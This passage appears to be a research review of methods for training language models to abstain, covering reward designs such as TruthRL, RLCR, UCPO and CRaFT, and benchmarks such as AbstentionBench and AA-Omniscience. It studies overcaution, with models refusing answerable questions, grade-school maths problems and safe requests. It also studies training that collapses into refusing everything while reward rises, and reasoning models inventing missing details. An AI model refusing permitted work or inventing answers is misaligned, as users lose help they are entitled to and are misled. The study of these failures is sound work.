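Later researchers who used R-Tuning for comparison implemented it in different ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, taught models to give the reference answer to every question and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and counted "unsure" as abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, replaced the reference answer to each unknown question with "I don't know". They labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

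This rule counts many lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picked birthdays evenly at random would give the right date at least once in 256 tries about half the time, so about half of the birthdays it had never seen would count as known. The rule is even weaker on yes-or-no questions. If a model wrongly says nine times out of ten that the island rail flies, at least one of its 256 answers will almost certainly be right, and the question will count as known. If the label instead depends on a single answer, a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled unknown.

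The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model that gave the sampled answers. Fine-tuning can teach that model some of the missing facts and make it forget others, but the labels stay the same. Correct labels for the new version require sampling again, which for 10,000 questions with 256 answers each means 2.56 million answers.

Training a model to say it does not know can also make it decline questions unlike those in the training set. Wei and colleagues used their version of R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, then tested it on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. The model declined 91% of the problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training.

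### How ordinary reinforcement learning removes abstention

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because it scores the responses that the current model gives. Most of the studies here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

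Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Under a binary reward, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1 point. If a group of responses contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", every reward is the same, so the model learns nothing from that group. If the group contains a right answer, "I don't know" has a negative advantage. The reward can therefore only discourage abstention. When Wei and colleagues trained models with this reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero.

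Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) call this kind of loss a "hallucination tax". They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models stop declining problems that had no answer. A developer who only wants a model to solve more problems can therefore accidentally remove its ability to say "I don't know".

### TruthRL

In TruthRL, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0, so the break-even confidence is 50%.

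The same threshold appears within each group. Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative, that is, when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If a model gives one right answer, two wrong answers and two "I don't know" replies, the mean reward is −0.2. The advantages are then about +1.6 for the right answer, −1.1 for each wrong answer and +0.3 for each abstention. If it gives three right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.4 and abstaining has an advantage of −0.5.

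Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's average results when it answered without search results. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
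| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. R-Tuning made Llama abstain almost as often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than before. It worked better on Qwen, where the share of answers that were wrong fell from 73% to 54%, compared with 41% for TruthRL. Fine-tuning on reference answers did the most harm. Wei and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know encourages it to go beyond its knowledge in general.

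The paper's most often quoted results come from CRAG with search results in the prompt, where TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The training therefore improved the model's answers as well as teaching it to withhold some.

Wei and colleagues also combined TruthRL with the 256-sample labels, giving 1 point for abstaining on questions labelled unknown. The average score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Labels that were wrong from the start could also have caused a drop this small.

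### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. The break-even confidence is 25% with a reward of −0.5, 50% with 0 and 75% with 0.5. On CRAG with search results, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, respectively.

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, because it gave the highest score. But the score also gives 0 for abstaining, so the comparison favours the model trained with that reward. If the score gave half a point for abstaining instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would win by 51.6 to 49.2.

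In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite | Qwen |
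|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, which is sensible because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At higher rewards, both models abstained more often, and Granite eventually stopped answering altogether.

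This was not the best policy for Granite. When abstaining earned 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. At that accuracy, an answer earns an average of 0.43 points, so Granite should have kept giving those answers even when abstaining earned 0.3. But the test had only about 100 questions, so the 71% figure is based on about 21 answers.

Jha and colleagues found the opposite problem on open-ended maths questions. Before training, Granite almost never replied "I don't know" to these, even when the prompt allowed it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes gives, so the model never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25.

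To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples of abstention. Labelling a random 30% of the questions "I don't know" worked better than labelling the questions that the model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning, the model with random labels got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the model with error-based labels got 21% right and 34% wrong. This does not show that random labels are better in principle, because about 60% of the error-based labels were "I don't know", and the researchers think that this damaged the model too much for reinforcement learning to repair.

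The version of Granite that never abstained got 34% of the maths questions wrong. With random labels, the model declined 39% of the questions, and 43% of the answers it gave were wrong. Reinforcement learning had made Granite more reliable by improving its answers, but adding abstention made the answers it gave less reliable.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

A model can instead answer every question and learn to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues describe this method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). It subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), apart from the symbol c, the reward is

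R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer at 10% earns −0.01. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A developer can then withhold answers below any confidence threshold and change the threshold without retraining the model.

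The choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also rewards an accurate confidence, but it makes uncertain answers very costly. Even with the best possible q, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 65%. The model can earn 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task in which a model had to choose among several arms. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid choice with 0% confidence almost every time, and its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

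*The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes the difference to the Brier penalty's upper limit of 1. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that this limit is not enough on its own. If a model earned only the Brier part of the reward, its expected penalty would be p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being correct. This penalty is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong, so on any question where p was below 50%, the model could reduce its penalty by giving a less accurate answer. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. RLCR weights them equally, so the expected reward is p², which is almost flat near zero and gives the model little incentive to improve on its hardest questions.

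### Why models stop answering

Other models can also collapse into constant abstention, as Granite did. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on maths problems with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3 8B, which already solved about 75% of the test problems, almost never expressed uncertainty after training. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 19%, moved towards always expressing uncertainty when the reward for doing so was 0.5 or 0.8.

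Zeng and colleagues blame the way GRPO compares each response with the group's average. When most responses in a group are right, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less probable. When few are right, abstaining is an easy way to earn a reward, and the model stops trying to solve the problem.

The first half of this explanation is not clearly a fault in GRPO. If "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5, it falls below the average exactly when more than half of the attempted answers are right, which is when the model should answer. The second half describes a more serious problem, because a model that stops attempting hard problems cannot learn to solve them.

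Their method, UCPO, calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U

where R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. If one of eight responses is right, one is wrong and six are uncertain, γ is −0.34, so training pushes the model back towards answering. But if six are right, one is wrong and one is uncertain, γ is 0.33. The model then gets some encouragement to abstain on a question that it usually answers correctly, although the right answers get more.

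On the maths tests, UCPO raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 75.5% to 79.6% for Qwen and from 19.1% to 28.5% for Llama. These figures do not account for coverage, so they do not show whether the models abstain on the right questions.

Che and colleagues explain how a model can come to refuse questions it can answer. They write the probability of answering as σ = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a score inside the model that training adjusts. The effect of the reward on v is proportional to σ(1 − σ), so a model that rarely answers learns little from the reward for answering, because it rarely receives it. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and almost zero when it answers once in 100,000 tries.

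Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version. This may not prevent a collapse, because the penalty's pull on v fades along with the reward's. If v₀ is the starting score, the penalty's pull is proportional to σ(1 − σ)(v − v₀), which contains the same factor, σ(1 − σ), as the reward's pull.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. Half the training questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right; the other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. Answering everything earns an average of −0.8 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.3. But the early losses make the model less likely to answer either kind of question, because it uses partly the same internal mechanisms to decide whether to answer each. If it stops answering altogether,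 its average reward rises from −0.8 to 0, and a developer who watches only the reward may think the training has worked.

Che and colleagues produced such a collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so those questions had caused the collapse. The same thing happened in all three runs. In a single run with the 7B version, the model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

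They had built training sets on which answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. These experiments show that collapse can happen, but not that it is common. TruthRL avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest this may be because answering everything would not have lost points on its training data. That can't fully explain the result, because before TruthRL training, Qwen2.5 7B got 31% of CRAG questions right and 48% wrong without search results, so answering everything would probably have lost points on similar training questions. After TruthRL training, it still answered about a third of the CRAG questions.

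GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty a developer sets for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight responses are "I don't know" and one is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether it loses 9 points or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A lone right answer has an advantage of +√7. Once answers are rare, GRPO therefore reinforces any answer with a better than 50% chance of being right, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90%.

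### How well the reward controls the rate of answering

A model can also keep answering many questions, at nearly the same rate, when the reward for abstaining changes. Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train three models on three sets of factual questions, with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 74%, 73% and 73%, although the break-even confidence rose from 25% to 75%.

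When the reward for abstaining was −1, abstaining was no better than answering wrongly, and the models answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, but further increases made little difference.

This conflicts with the results of Jha and colleagues, whose models ranged from never abstaining to abstaining on 41% or 100% of questions. Their models were smaller, and the exam questions listed "I don't know" as an option, which may have made it easier for the reward to affect how often the models chose it. Until someone tests this explanation, a developer can't assume that a given reward will produce the intended rate of answering.

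Che and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by making the model answer every question during training. Their method is close to RLCR but gives correctness twice the weight of the Brier penalty. On the mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused the collapse, the smaller Qwen model's coverage at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the model's confidence from its hidden states with a probe, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well if the model stated its confidence in words.

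### Answering better or abstaining better

TruthRL could reduce the share of wrong answers in two ways, by improving the model's answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing it with selective answering, which applies a confidence threshold to the starting model. They adjusted the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The risk is then

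r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate and c is coverage. G_ans, the answering ability, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 40 questions, 34 of which it originally got wrong. On the 60 it still answers, the number of wrong answers falls from 16 to 13, so the risk is 13/60, or about 22%. The formula gives the same result with G_ans = 0.05 and G_dis = 0.85.

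The table gives average values for the nine combinations of model and question set, with a reward of 0 for abstaining.

| Method | Withheld answers that were wrong | Net gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. Its advantage came from giving better answers. The reported figures imply that the starting models got about 55% of the questions wrong on average, so withholding answers at random would have scored about 55%. The threshold on token probability scored only slightly higher, so a researcher who compared TruthRL with that threshold alone would have concluded that TruthRL was much better at choosing when to abstain.

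The two methods may withhold different answers even though their averages are equal. Semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that a model repeats every time, such as those from applying a familiar pattern too broadly. TruthRL might catch more of these errors and miss more of those that vary between samples, but Zhang and colleagues did not count the two kinds separately.

### Training for accuracy, then applying a threshold

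If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer might do just as well by training only for accuracy and then using a confidence threshold to decide when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained models with the binary reward, which by itself stops models from abstaining, and then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence.

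The table shows the average risk with coverage matched to that of each abstention-trained model. Both threshold methods use a probe to measure confidence.

| Abstention training method | Risk with that method | Threshold on the starting model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward of 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model, so the abstention training was not worthwhile in these tests. TruthRL did better than that threshold and slightly worse than TAPS. Across all three rewards for abstaining, TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

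This small advantage depends on one model. TAPS beat TruthRL by about 5 points on Qwen3 8B, which reasons before answering, but did slightly worse on average on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, TAPS and TruthRL were almost equal overall. TAPS has a clearer practical advantage, because a developer can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Adding a threshold to TruthRL can only lower its coverage, because there are no answers to the questions the model has already declined.

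Training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so developers need to check for this. In Llama, semantic entropy, P(True) and token probability became noticeably worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A probe retrained on the new model lost much less of this ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions and without search results. They trained each model separately for each question set, so the results do not show how well either method would work on a new kind of question. They left out any question on which either method gave an unusable reply. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300, and nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked as wrong.

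### Training a separate model to check the answers

Another October 2026 study reached a similar conclusion with a larger model, Qwen3 14B. Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning to a learned selector, a separately fine-tuned copy of the model that judges whether an answer is right. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The original model still wrote every answer, and the system released an answer only if the selector's calibrated confidence was above a threshold.

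The table shows averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. The row for reinforcement learning shows the best of four versions on TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
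| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two of 2,000 answers. Recalibrating the filter's scores on the selector's 8,000 training answers made almost no difference, so the selector must have learned something the original score did not contain.

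The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. The reinforcement learning results varied widely between the three runs of each version, and none of the changes Terven and colleagues tried made a reliable difference. They also trained on only 504 questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 for each model. However, the selector's three runs took only 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

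Terven and colleagues point out one reason why reinforcement learning may have struggled. If every response in a group is an answer, a larger penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the change. The model can learn from the size of the penalty only when a group contains both answers and abstentions, which is rare for a model that nearly always answers.

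Every method scored worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, than always abstaining would have. The selector ranked answers there much better than the original model did (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65), but Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA. Part of the poor result came from strict grading, which marked some valid answers as wrong. After a partial human review, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining.

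## The trade-off between wrong answers and excessive refusals

A developer who trains a model to abstain or sets a confidence threshold has to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid wrong ones. Suppose a model's best answer is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. Policy A answers all 1,000. Policy B declines 350 and Policy C declines 600, mostly questions the model would have got wrong.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
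|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 550 | 390 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 50 | 210 |
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 60% | 55% | 39% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% | 1.6% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 200 | 450 | 380 |

Policy A has the highest accuracy, B has the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones, and C has the lowest share of wrong answers. Moving from A to B avoids six wrong answers for every right answer lost. Moving from B to C avoids 90 wrong answers but loses 160 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerable harm.

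Another weakness of the share of wrong answers is that withholding right answers improves it. If policy B also declined 100 of the questions it had answered correctly, it would still give 100 wrong answers, but its score would fall from 100/450 (22%) to 100/550 (18%).

A researcher can count withheld right answers only by finding out how the model would have answered the questions it declined. For example, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, it gave more right answers, which suggests that it normally withholds about a quarter of the right answers it could give. Most published test results include no such figure, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the declined questions a model could have answered correctly.

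### Conflicting and outdated labels

Fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" labels can make it answer far fewer questions correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite earlier experiments in which this training cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on another set of factual questions. They attribute these drops to two kinds of conflict in the labels.

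Similar questions can have opposite labels. Suppose a model knows where one retired surveyor was born but not where another was. The training data then pairs the first question with a town and the second with "I don't know", although the model's hidden states may be nearly the same for both. Zhu and colleagues found many near-matches between the hidden states of questions labelled "I don't know" and those of questions labelled with an answer.

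Labels can also go out of date as training changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on exam questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability the model gave to the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. That figure overstates the problem, because it counts any rise, even from 20% to 21%. On TriviaQA, they measured the share of sampled answers that were right, which rose for only 12% to 23% of such questions.

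Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both conflicts:

1. The developer measures how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is.
2. The developer runs a short trial training on questions that the model answers correctly and confidently, then measures again.
3. The developer discards the questions that the model got wrong but was starting to get right.
4. From the remaining questions, the developer keeps the right answers about which the model was most certain, and labels the wrong answers about which it was least certain "I don't know".

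The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. "Plain labels" means labelling every question by whether the model got it right.

| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Plain labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | Before training | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
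| TriviaQA | Plain labels | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT is supposed to reduce excessive refusal, but on MMLU it more than doubled refusals and lowered accuracy by another 10.6 points. Across two models and four tests, it produced fewer right answers than plain labels in seven of eight comparisons, and fewer wrong answers in the same seven, so it mostly moved the models from something like policy B towards policy C. If conflicting labels were the main cause of excessive refusal, removing them should have restored some right answers. The mix of labels may matter more, since four out of five training examples were "I don't know" in every version.

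Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT is better because of its Truthful Helpfulness Score, which works out as

score = right − (r₀/w₀) × wrong

where r₀ and w₀ are the shares of right and wrong answers before training. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore depends on how good the starting model was. It is about 2 for Llama 3 on MMLU but only 0.4 for Llama 2 on the hardest test, although a wrong answer is no less harmful to the user in the second case. On MMLU, CRaFT beats plain labels by 13.6 points on this score. With a penalty of 1, it would win by only 1.4.

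CRaFT also does little about errors that come from applying a familiar pattern too broadly. It labels only the least certain wrong answers "I don't know", so it would probably leave a confident claim that the island rail flies out of its training data.

### Misleading cues in the question

A model may also learn to decline questions because of features that have little to do with what it knows. If most training questions labelled "I don't know" ask for the exact birthday of an obscure person, the model may start to decline any request for an exact date. The refusals can also spread to other kinds of task. For example, R-Tuning on factual questions led Llama to decline most grade-school maths problems.

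Policy refusals can go wrong in the same way. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) tests whether models refuse safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The word "kill" doesn't reliably show whether a request is harmful, any more than the words "exact date" reliably show whether a model has the answer. Policy refusals can also lower scores on tests of knowledge, but the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis considers the effect too small to matter in its current tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

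### Retrieved documents that unsettle a model

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. This should reduce refusals, but poor search results can increase them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026). They asked Qwen2.5 7B short factual questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one useful document among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording or meaning, to make them hard to dismiss.

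The table covers only questions that the model could usually answer without documents. The shares of right answers are derived from the other two columns. "Trained with irrelevant documents" refers to a version fine-tuned to ignore such documents and give the right answer if it knew it, or say "I don't know" otherwise.

| Documents in the prompt | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
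| None | Original | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| None | R-Tuning | 56% | 34% | 11% |
| Ten irrelevant | Original | 15% | 50% | 36% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 14% | 18% | 68% |
| Ten irrelevant | Trained with irrelevant documents | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | Original | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | Trained with irrelevant documents | 80% | 3% | 17% |

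When given ten irrelevant documents, the original model declined more than a third of the questions it could otherwise have answered and got another half wrong. R-Tuning replaced most of the wrong answers with refusals but did not recover any right ones. A user who saw only the refusals would reasonably conclude that the model lacked the information.

Developers may want some of these refusals. A company whose chatbot answers from the company's own documents, for example, may prefer "I don't know" to a possibly outdated answer from the model's memory. Zhou and colleagues count such a refusal as excessive because they compare it with what the model could do on its own. But this does not excuse the wrong answers, which were more common than the refusals in the original model.

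Training with irrelevant documents recovered most of the lost answers, but the model then declined 17% of the questions it could already answer, even when one of the documents contained the answer. It seems to have learned to treat documents in general as unreliable. Versions trained to answer every question never declined when given ten irrelevant documents, but they got about a third of such questions wrong.

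Zhou and colleagues did better by asking the model each question twice, once with the documents and once without. If the model was confident without them, or if adding them made it much less certain, the system could use the answer the model gave without them. With the version trained on irrelevant documents, this cut refusals of known questions from 27% to 18% and wrong answers from 16% to 6%. The method needs extra computation, and the researchers tested it in an artificial setting where every document was irrelevant.

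### Refusal as overgeneralisation

In all these examples, the model refuses questions because they resemble ones it was right to refuse. The resemblance may be in the model's internal activity, the wording or the documents that come with the question. A model that declines every request for a birthday because it could not answer the one about the surveyor has applied a good general rule to an exception, as has a model that says the rail flies because most birds do.

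The comparison also suggests why adding more examples of abstention may not help. Training a model only on unanswerable questions about birthdays gives it no evidence that it can answer others, just as showing it only sparrows and swifts gives it no evidence that some birds are flightless. The training data therefore needs pairs of similar questions with different labels, but CRaFT is designed to remove such pairs. They can be useful only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes the two questions, such as the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

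### AbstentionBench

Excessive refusal was not the main problem in a large 2025 comparison of models that had no special abstention training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They grouped the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios:

- Nobody knows the answer.
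- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context leaves out a necessary detail.
- It is unclear what the user means.

Kirichenko and colleagues adapted three of the sets from existing maths and science tests by copying problems and deleting everything before the final question. For example, a problem about how many apples someone had left might no longer include the starting number. The other sets included questions about medicine, moral dilemmas and web searches.

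The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted a lack of knowledge, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Llama 3.1 8B classified the replies, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. This could mean that models recognise the typical form of an unanswerable question more easily than they notice a missing fact. A question about the distant future looks unanswerable, whereas a medical question with one detail missing looks much like any other medical question. Increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

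Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, the subjects developers train these models on most. The models often invented missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

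*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem cannot be solved but fail to abstain. Both results fit the evidence that reinforcement learning discourages abstention when it rewards only right answers. AbstentionBench also found that Tülu 3 abstained less after its final training stage, which used automatically checked answers.

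Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so they concentrated on recall. But a model with high precision on this benchmark could still make many excessive refusals in ordinary use, where far more of the questions have answers. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones. Its precision is 40/45, or 89%. If there were 900 answerable questions and the model still abstained on 5% of them, its precision would be 40/85, or 47%.

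Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results do not show how well the newest models abstain. A carefully written instruction improved abstention, but they doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

### AA-Omniscience

More recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, launched in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. For this version, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had already published, added new ones and corrected errors. Models answer without tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the answers.

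The test has three measures, which match those in the table of policies. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

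A hallucination rate of 69% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 69% of the time instead of declining or answering only in part. The name is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the three best models on each measure, and the table shows the leader on each. The figures marked "about" or "at most" follow from the published ones. For example, Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, the third-place score.

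| Model | Leads on | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Accuracy | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Net score | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hallucination rate | at most about 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Again, a different model does best on each measure. Fable gives the most right answers but rarely abstains when it does not have one. Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Argon gives even fewer wrong answers, but it answers less than half of the questions correctly. Reporting only Argon's 4% wrong answers or only Fable's 68% right answers would leave out most of what a user needs to know.

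The models differ in the facts they have learned as well as in how readily they answer, so these figures don't show that Argon refuses excessively. It may have declined many questions it could have answered correctly, or it may never have learned the answers. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to ask the models for a best guess whenever they declined.

Low hallucination rates are fairly new. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the first version of the test was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The two versions of the test use different questions, so the drop from 17% to 4% does not measure progress exactly.

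By the same measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini had a hallucination rate of 33% and o4-mini had a rate of 99% in OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, although their accuracy was almost the same. GPT-5-thinking-mini's net score was still −4, slightly worse than if it had declined every question.

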